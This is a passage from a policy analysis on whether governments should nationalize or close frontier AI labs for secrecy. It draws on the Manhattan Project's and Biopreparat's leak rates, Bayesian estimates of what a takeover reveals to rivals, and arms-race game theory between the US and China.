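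Soghoian is probably right about the long run, and the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support the point. But a secret about encryption only has to last until people have replaced the weak systems. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so even six months of delay would protect a lot of data. That is a reason to keep attack methods secret for a while, but not to stop searching for new weaknesses, because defenders also need to know whether the replacements have flaws.

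A lab that gave the NSA a first look at a flaw also could not be sure that the agency would want it fixed, because the NSA can no longer use a repaired flaw to break foreign codes. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Soghoian's remark that nobody knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced an official standard for generating encryption keys, which the standards body withdrew after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

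Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on December 6 and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. OpenAI depends on official goodwill, so Altman has an interest in supporting the government. But he described encryption as something of a special case, so his support would not extend to the training methods that give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

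The NSA may already have more influence than these proposals suggest. VandeHei writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. His sources for this are all unnamed, and the article does not identify the models. If the account is accurate, officials can already keep some American capabilities out of public view by privately asking a lab to wait.

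Private requests work only while the labs agree to them. The government could probably use export controls against a lab that refused, as it did in June, but only to keep technology from foreigners. It has no obvious way to require an American researcher to hold a clearance if the researcher's employer has no government contract. Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography or AI, and the courts would then have to answer the constitutional question they left open in the *Progressive* case.

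## State ownership and closed projects: what they would protect

A lab can refuse a private request or turn down a contract, so several proposals would put the state in charge of frontier AI. Some amount to nationalization, in which the government owns or fully directs the labs. Others would leave the shares in private hands but give the government most of the control. The usual model is the Manhattan Project.

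### Proposals for a national project

The best-known proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders manufacturers must fill first. Despite the name, the recommendation mentions neither state ownership nor secrecy. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, also took the Manhattan Project as a model for AI "moonshots".

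In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted something more thorough, with some form of government AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought a joint venture resembling the Defense Department's relationship with Lockheed Martin could suffice, without literal nationalization. He thought security alone was reason enough for the project.

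Harris and Harris would put the Department of Energy in overall charge because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work day to day. They would therefore have the labs do the research while the government supervised security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

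A president might be able to create such a project without taking ownership of any lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the executive make companies accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government used those powers to reserve most of the country's AI chips, nobody else could complete a frontier training run.

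Other calls for public ownership have little to do with secrecy. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to a few very rich people controlling such a dangerous technology. A partial stake would not hide anything. The government has owned part of the chipmaker Intel since 2025, and Intel still publishes its accounts.

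The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that state control will grow gradually instead. In its account, officials first ask for information about models and computing clusters, then gain a say over releases, and then move some of the work into classified facilities. They would consider a takeover only if all this failed or a crisis changed their minds. The United States has already begun this process. An executive order in 2026 invited labs to show officials their models 30 days before release, and a draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization". But the article argues that formal nationalization is not close, because questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law would take too long to resolve.

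### The case against a takeover

The broadest objection comes from Adam Thierer, who told Congress in 2025 how much DeepSeek had surprised him. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that both full ownership and partial stakes would require the government to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, whereas companies find out what works by competing. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

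Thierer is defending competition and says little about spies, but if competition keeps American labs ahead, a closed project might protect their secrets very well while letting their lead shrink.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large national programme but want it to be public, like the Apollo moon landings. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that knowledge of AI has spread irreversibly since 2017 and that trying to lock it up would probably fail and slow the country down. They also fear that secrecy would make the public distrust AI. Nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, by their count, yet its association with weapons helped turn the public against it.

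The argument holds for methods that are already public, but it is weaker for unpublished methods, which a closed project would mainly protect.

Governments keep most military technology secret without owning the industries behind it. A bomber needs steel, electricity and computers that anyone can buy, and the air force guards only the design and a few special parts. If officials mainly want to hide what the military does with AI, they can similarly buy a commercial model and classify the system they build around it. This would be simpler than state ownership, but it would not hide how good the commercial model is.

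### The Manhattan Project's security record

The Manhattan Project was far larger than any AI lab. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that it had 125,310 workers at its peak in mid-1944. Turnover was high, so he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or one American in 250.

Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* quotes Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When he asked at his job interview what the work would be, he was told only that it was secret. The project's managers could keep the purpose from them because people can run a factory without knowing what its product is for.

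Information still got out often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. In 1943 they investigated Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons had mentioned the devastating energy in uranium-235. The source was a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A more serious leak came the next year, when a newspaper report gave the name and location of a secret city, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and hinted at explosives, according to the Nuclear Museum.

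None of this exposed the project to Germany or Japan. Most Americans learned of it on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plants and workforce to those of the whole American car industry, so an operation of that size had stayed hidden for about three years.

The Soviet Union, an ally at the time, was much better informed. The Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) describes Soviet spies in positions of trust inside the project. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not an American trick. The project's security staff missed this. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an official history written in 1944,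 according to which prompt action had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount of Project information".

These figures allow a rough estimate of the leak rate among people who really knew the secret. Los Alamos had about 2,000 staff, and historians have identified four Soviet spies there. Over two years, that is about one spy per 1,000 staff per year. At the same rate, a core team of 300 AI researchers would have a 74% chance of keeping a method secret for a year. The true rate at Los Alamos may have been higher, since some spies may have escaped notice and the staff grew to 2,000 only gradually. But all four identified spies had communist sympathies, and a Chinese intelligence service would probably have to rely more on money, national loyalty or threats to relatives.

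The theft also did less damage than a similar one would in AI. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the bomb in August 1949, about four years after Fuchs and Hall handed over the design, because it first had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium. Using stolen model weights involves no such delay, so a national AI project with the Manhattan Project's security record could lose much of its lead in a day.

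### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for much longer. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. Behind this cover, it prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases for use in war. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the organisation had employed about 30,000 people and the whole weapons programme about twice as many.

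Western governments had some warning. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious, but some respected scientists found the explanation plausible, and nobody outside the country could disprove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States three years later, and by then the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the programme existed.

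Biopreparat therefore went about 16 years before an insider explained it to the West. One such defector among 30,000 people over 16 years gives a leak rate of about 2 in a million per person per year, half of Grimes's lowest estimate and roughly 500 times lower than the rate at Los Alamos. The rate is lower partly because it counts all the staff, most of whom knew only a small part of the programme. But they also lived in a country that controlled travel, censored the press and gave them no other employer to join. An American project could not copy those conditions. China's travel restrictions on its AI researchers are a mild version of the Soviet travel controls.

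Biopreparat's cover story also helped keep its work secret. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment. A data center offers similar cover for a secret training run.

### What is different about AI

The American bomb and the Soviet weapons were secret almost from the start, so neither government had to withdraw a product that people relied on. Consumers and businesses already use frontier AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general-purpose capability to the public. Taking AI away from its users would be much more noticeable than never offering it.

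Private ownership also makes secrecy harder. Before the Second World War, American nuclear physics consisted of small university groups, and the government later built and paid for the factories. The AI industry already has its own factories, investors and staff. If the government took over a lab, thousands of people would already know its methods, and the government could not force them to stay.

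Several American companies are also close to the frontier. If the government made only one of them secret, the others would soon reach the same results and sell them. The secret would last only until the nearest American competitor caught up. That competitor may be weeks or a few months behind, so an eight-month lead over Chinese labs would hardly matter. To keep the secret longer, the government would have to bring every leading lab into the closed project or stop the rest from training comparable models.

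### Effects on each channel

The comparison below assumes the strongest case, in which the government owns all the leading labs and can decide what they sell. "Orders and contracts" means control without ownership.

| Channel | State ownership | Orders and contracts | What a rival could still learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | Leaves open | Leave open | Satellite images of sites, cooling and power lines |
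| Money | Narrows | Leave mostly open | Sums voted by Congress, and suppliers' accounts |
| Papers | Closes for the project's own work | Close if the lab agrees | Work by universities and foreign labs |
| Products | Closes if the state ends sales | Close while the lab can afford it | Models already on sale |
| Staff | Narrows | Narrow | The memories of people who leave |
| Spies | Narrows | Narrow almost as much | Whatever a trusted insider passes on |
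| Disclosure law | Mostly closes | Narrow | Leaks from Congress, and requests for unclassified records |

State ownership would do the least to keep buildings secret. The project could avoid local permits by building on federal land, but Harris and Harris want new data centers far from cities, where a gigawatt of new construction would be easy to find in satellite images. They also worry about requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The law covers federal agencies but generally not private companies, so a government takeover could let people request records they can't request today. Classified records are exempt, but routine papers about water, roads and electricity might not be.

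A state-owned lab would not need to publish a prospectus or quarterly reports, but its funding would be too large to hide as the Manhattan Project's was. Wellerstein puts that project's cost at $2 billion, under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. The American intelligence budget is about $100 billion a year, and the government publishes the total. Nvidia and the companies that build data centers would also keep reporting their sales to shareholders.

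Harris and Harris would reduce the burden by letting private investors share the profits from models that the project judged safe to sell. But those investors would want to see accounts and forecasts, which would again give outsiders information that state ownership had restricted.

Products are where ownership makes the biggest difference, because a state-owned lab could go without customers for as long as Congress paid.

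Merging the labs would do more than any confidentiality rule could to stop researchers from carrying methods between American labs, as they often do now, because they would have no comparable employer to move to. Some would still leave for universities, start-ups or foreign companies and take what they remembered with them.

A single guarded site would give spies fewer entrances than several commercial offices do, and intelligence agencies could protect it directly. But merging the labs would also put all their best methods in one place. A senior spy in the merged project might learn both OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods, while a spy at OpenAI today does not automatically learn Anthropic's. Harris and Harris think guards and vetting would not be enough, and would combine the project with operations to disrupt China's own AI work.

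### What closing the labs would cost

The government would first have to acquire the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair payment for property that the government takes. The price would include the companies' compute commitments as well as their shares, and Anthropic's commitments alone are about $800 billion. Chessen and Martell estimate that a project on the Manhattan Project's scale, about 0.4% of the economy, would cost $100 billion a year today, so Anthropic's commitments equal about eight years of such spending.

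If sales stopped, taxpayers would also have to replace the revenue, and the benefit to research would be small. By Kahn's figures, switching the computing that serves Anthropic's customers over to research would increase total research computing by about a quarter. That equals about one month of progress at the present growth rate of effective compute.

Merging the labs would help more. If three labs of equal size pooled their chips for one training run, they would have three times the compute of any one lab, a gain of about five months. They could also share methods that they now hide from one another. But according to Harris and Harris, several teams have provisionally concluded that no existing data center can be made secure enough for such a project. Building a new gigawatt site would take at least a year, so the merged project would have to either wait or start on less secure machines.

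Merging also produces a one-time gain, while delays from security and bureaucracy accumulate. Nobody knows how much a closed AI project would slow down, but as an illustration, a 20% slowdown would cancel the five-month gain in about two years. The project would also try fewer ideas unless its managers deliberately let teams compete. The Manhattan Project worked fast under tight security, but it had a clear target, wartime loyalty and no commercial competitors bidding for its staff.

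The loss of foreign researchers would be the hardest to repair. Harris and Harris suggest that private firms could vet them faster than the government's clearance system, and that an executive order could let labs dismiss people who fail. If even a fifth of senior researchers failed or refused vetting, some would probably continue the same work abroad. The Manhattan Project could not be very selective either. Fuchs, a German refugee with a communist past, arrived with the British team after the British government had approved him.

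That history is also a warning about sharing the project with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models at one cluster and give several countries a say. The partnership would keep more foreign talent and money than a purely national project. But every government that joined would need to know some of the project's secrets, and each would vet its own people.

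Customers abroad might also leave. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American restrictions make Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because the US government cannot cut off access to them.

### State control and open weights in China

China shows that a government can have great power over its labs without owning them or making them secretive. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Officials can influence a company through data rules, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms, so they seldom need to seize it.

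Chinese officials also have reasons not to take over the labs. The best Chinese labs depend on young engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to change plans quickly. A state-owned lab that lost its researchers or spent its time on reports to officials could fall behind even with plenty of chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. According to the article, a takeover is likely only in exceptional cases, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable lab that refused to follow guidance, and even then Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences and limits on foreign access.

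Beijing could probably stop its labs from publishing weights much faster than Washington could stop an American company, and without a long court fight. So far it has mostly done the opposite, and the body that oversees its central state-owned companies has encouraged them to support open-source work. This makes sense for a country that is behind, because open models attract foreign users and developers, and the methods they reveal are often ones American labs have already surpassed. If a Chinese lab took the lead, publishing would reveal more that American labs didn't already know.

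Each country also misjudges how closely the other controls its labs. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, although an American official said in 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting the Chinese military.

### Which secrets need ownership

Protecting the weights of an unreleased model requires isolated computers, vetted staff and help from intelligence agencies. A contract can provide all of these without state ownership, and a law could require the same protection from a lab that refused to sign.

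The government would need to own a lab to protect its training methods only if the lab would not cooperate. It can classify what it owns or pays for, so a takeover would avoid most of the legal difficulty of silencing private researchers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers a law that would instead let agencies classify sensitive AI research done outside government. That would be far cheaper than buying the labs, but it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Compulsory contracts under the Defense Production Act would also face doubts, because nobody has used that act to close a whole field of research.

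The case for state ownership is strongest if the goal is to hide how capable the best models are for longer than the few months by which labs already delay releases. The government could order every American lab to stop selling its best models, but after a year or two the companies would run short of money, and someone would have to replace the lost revenue. The government could do that as the owner or as the main buyer of the labs' work. If it were only the main buyer, the companies would still have shareholders, and their published accounts would show where the money came from.

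Government ownership and orders cannot hide the size of the data centers or recall methods that are already public. They also cannot stop a Chinese lab from making the same discovery, so even if the government owned every American lab, its lead would last only until that happened.

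## What a turn to secrecy would tell a rival

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for foreign scientists' responses to the discovery and found none. The best-known American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission because they had agreed to withhold their papers. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

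Besides the letter, Stalin had warnings from Soviet spies in Britain, who had been reporting on plans for a uranium bomb since autumn 1941. He approved a project later in 1942, but it stayed small until Hiroshima showed in August 1945 that the bomb worked. The missing papers revealed that an effort existed, but not how far it had got or what methods it used.

### When silence is evidence

An outsider can learn from a research group's silence only if they expected the group to publish. Suppose a group publishes an average of three papers a year on a subject, at random intervals. The chance that it publishes none in a given year is e^−3, or about 5%, so one quiet group means little. If four such groups publish independently, the chance that none of them publishes in a given year is about 6 in a million. An observer who sees all four go quiet can therefore be almost sure that they have a reason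 in common.

The observer still has to guess the reason for the silence. In 1942 many physicists had left their usual research for radar and other war work, which would also have reduced the number of papers in the journals. Flyorov guessed right, but someone who made the same inference about every subject that disappeared from the journals during the war would often have been wrong.

American AI labs already withhold their main training methods, so a rival would hardly notice a few more missing papers. It would learn more if other habits changed, such as if a lab that releases a model every few months skipped a year, or if well-known researchers stopped appearing at conferences. A rival would also learn more from silence on a narrow subject than from general silence, because it could identify the subject. When OpenAI's order to stop code-breaking research leaked, outsiders learned which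 branch of mathematics to worry about.

### How far a takeover should change an estimate

A rival would notice a government takeover of the labs much more easily than a gap in the journals. How much the rival should infer from a takeover depends on how often governments take over labs for other reasons.

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20% chance that American labs are close to a capability that would give the United States a lasting military advantage. They also think there is a 60% chance that Washington would nationalize the labs if they were close, and a 10% chance if they were not. Out of 100 such situations, the labs would be close in 20, and Washington would nationalize them in 12 of those. It would also nationalize them in 8 of the other 80. Seeing a takeover would therefore raise the analysts' estimate from 20% to 60%, because the labs would be close in 12 of the 20 takeovers.

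If Washington would nationalize 40% of the time even without a decisive capability, there are 32 such takeovers instead of 8, and the estimate rises only to 12 in 44, or about 27%. How far the estimate rises depends on how much likelier nationalization is with a decisive capability than without one. That ratio is 6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

| Chance of a takeover if no decisive capability is near | Estimate after a takeover | Estimate if no takeover happens |
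|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

*A rival's estimate that the leader is near a decisive capability, starting from 20%*

The last column shows that when a takeover would be revealing, a government helps to keep a rival calm by leaving its labs alone. In the bottom row, a takeover reveals nothing because the government would be just as likely to do it either way.

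American politics has moved somewhat towards the bottom row. President Trump's and Senator Sanders's calls for public ownership have little to do with secrecy, and the June export order was about a flaw in two models' safeguards. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, was presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project but did not take over any lab. After these events, an analyst in Beijing could explain Washington's next intervention in many ways.

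A takeover could even look like weakness. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute Washington's policies to growing anxiety about China's progress. Anyone who holds that view might see nationalization as an attempt to rescue a shrinking lead.

The signal is stronger when the measure is expensive, because a government is unlikely to do that just to bluff. Renaming a department costs almost nothing, but stopping Anthropic from selling its best models would put much of the company's revenue at risk, and Washington would presumably want something valuable in return. A government takeover of a lab would also reveal more if it came soon after the lab had gone unusually quiet than if Congress had debated it for two years.

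On a simple view, the rival should take an action when its estimate exceeds the action's downside divided by the loss it would prevent. If a larger research programme costs a tenth of that loss, the threshold is 10%, and China should already have started one at an estimate of 20%. If the risk of war makes the downside of attacking American data centers half as large as the loss, the threshold is 50%. A takeover would cross that threshold if it raised the estimate to 60%, but not if it raised it to 27%. So a takeover provokes only the responses that the rival did not already find worthwhile, and these are the more dangerous ones.

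### The argument that a state project provokes rivals

The most complete version of this argument comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and takes its premises from people who want the United States to race for it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly:

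1. Nuclear powers are safe from conquest because each can retaliate. A decisive advantage would have to remove that ability, for example by letting one side find and destroy the other's missiles.
2. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence.
3. The rival would have to act before the project succeeded, since afterwards it could no longer deter anyone.
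4. It could try to steal the results and keep up. If security was too good for that, it would have a reason to attack the data centers and chip factories, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

The fourth step is a problem for anyone who wants a closed project, because better protection against spies gives a rival more reason to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy.

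Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions. The rival might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The rival might believe it could still win, but that requires a race too close to leave time for safety. Or the United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely because a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

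That last judgement is too confident, because those signs reveal a large effort but not how close it is to succeeding.

But a rival that can see a huge closed project but not its progress might assume the worst. In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about rockets helped persuade many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Better intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles ready when the United States had dozens, but Kennedy expanded the American force anyway.

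Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a national project from less strict premises. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Satellites would easily find the compound. China would have reason to interfere because it could lose if the project succeeded or if the Americans lost control of what they had built. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect sabotage, and their deterrence strategy depends on that threat.

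As precedent, they cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States seriously considered these plans but never carried them out, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. These cases suggest that leaders consider preventive attacks more often than they order them, especially against a nuclear power. Sabotage by hackers is easier to imagine, because the attacker could deny it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an indirect route to war as the greater concern, in which a race worsens existing tensions and a crisis over Taiwan escalates.

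Katzke and Futerman think both countries would rather hold back than race, as long as each trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other side is holding back, a state can expect:

- 10q points from holding back;
- 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q points from racing.

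Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so it can make sense even with quite a lot of suspicion. But this result depends on invented numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, q would have to be above one half. In either case, closing the labs would lower q, because a government that was holding back would have much less reason to close them.

### How China has reacted so far

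Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked people in China what might make their government take advanced AI much more seriously. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a prominent state-led American project would do it fastest, especially one that openly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could defeat their own purpose, and that a country with a lead might do better to keep quiet.

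This evidence is thin. Todd's notes come from a two-week trip, and the suggestion is a guess about how a secretive government would react to something that had not happened. But it points to a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan, which counts on China being slow to grasp how important the technology is, but recommends a national project that could convince China of that importance.

American policy in autumn 2026 offers a better test, though a mild one. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that on September 26 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about Washington's new use of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", said China respected the choice and called for more communication. Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force,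 a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) covered the announcement in a one-sentence video caption, without comment.

The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name and argued that it did nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

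Mei Yang took the changes more seriously in a Chinese essay of October 15, *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*. Mei reads them as a sign that Washington now treats AI as a national strategic project rather than mainly a matter for industry. The Force reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, and Mei compares it to the task groups that China's leaders set up to make ministries work together. But Mei also writes that current models are still clearly short of superintelligence, and suggests that the new name was partly meant to protect the industry from regulation. The changes altered Mei's view of Washington's intentions, but apparently not of American labs' capabilities.

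None of these reactions resembles the alarm that Katzke and Futerman predict, but they don't refute the prediction, because the measures closed no lab and hid no model. Both governments also had reasons to sound calm, since they had just agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and Beijing was unlikely to admit fear publicly. A stronger public reaction had come in the spring, when a Chinese analyst compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun. The analyst was responding to a capability that Anthropic itself had announced.

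This fits the Soviet case, in which Hiroshima did more than the missing papers to speed up the bomb project. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* argues that a country that showed off human-level AI would start a race, because its rivals would then know it was possible and have a reason to hurry. Openness can therefore provoke rivals too.

### Three replies

People who favour state control can reply that China is already racing, so there is nothing left to provoke. That is partly true. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be fully self-training, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself a very plain idea. But in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

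But the *Qiushi* article was a warning about risk, with no call for either a race or a slowdown. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that a shortage of resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. So China could still do considerably more than it does now, particularly in espionage, which a shortage of chips would not limit.

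A government could also tighten its control gradually, so that no single step looks alarming, but this helps less than it seems to because a rival can combine the steps. Suppose each step is only 1.3 times as likely if a decisive capability is near as if it is not. Seven independent steps would together be 6.3 times as likely, which would raise the estimate from 20% to about 61%, slightly more than the sudden takeover did. In Mei's essay, an outsider combines steps this way, treating a change of name, a White House lunch for technology executives and a new task force as parts of one plan.

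Gradual control does avoid alerting a rival if the steps share some ordinary cause. An analyst who decides after the second step that the administration simply likes to intervene in industry will learn very little from the next five.

The best reply is commercial cover. A lab could go on selling ordinary models while a small group worked on a classified one, and the company could explain new guards and stricter rules as protection against competitors. The government could then deny having a project. Biopreparat's vaccines gave the Soviet weapons programme that kind of cover. But cover is incompatible with open nationalization, which needs a public law and a budget. If the secret came out, the rival would learn about both the model and the deception, and would probably trust later American denials less.

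### Protection and visibility

The measures that best protect methods tend to be the ones outsiders notice first, because they change the way many people work, travel and publish.

| Measure | What it protects | What a rival would notice | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights more closely | Weights | Very little | Fear of criminals or competitors |
| Withholding one kind of result | One method | Missing papers on that subject | Commercial secrecy, or a dead end |
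| Clearances for research staff | Methods | Foreign researchers leaving, and new conditions in job adverts | A defence contract |
| Moving the core team to a closed site | Methods and weights | Construction, and well-known people dropping out of sight | Few |
| Ending sales of the best models | Capability | Customers losing access at once | A safety problem |
| Nationalizing every leading lab | Methods and capability | Laws, budgets and payments to shareholders | Politics |

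Weights largely escape the problem, since a lab can restrict access to a file without changing anything that outsiders see.

The earlier example of a secret method gives an idea of how much a rival's reaction could reduce the benefit of secrecy. In that example, a closed project that prevented every leak would have protected the lead for eight months instead of five, a gain of three. If the takeover alarmed the rival into working 25% faster, it would find the method on its own after 6.4 months, and the gain would shrink to 1.4. If the rival worked 60% faster, there would be no gain at all. Chinese labs probably could not speed up that much while they are short of chips, but a 25% increase seems possible.

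A government could avoid most of the signal by imposing strict security on every leading lab early, as a routine matter, before any of them had something decisive to hide. Security would then not have to change when one of them did. But the precautions would slow the labs from the start. At the 10% slowdown assumed earlier, two years of precautions would use up about 2.4 months of the lead, and the government would have to ask for them before it could point to any secret worth protecting.
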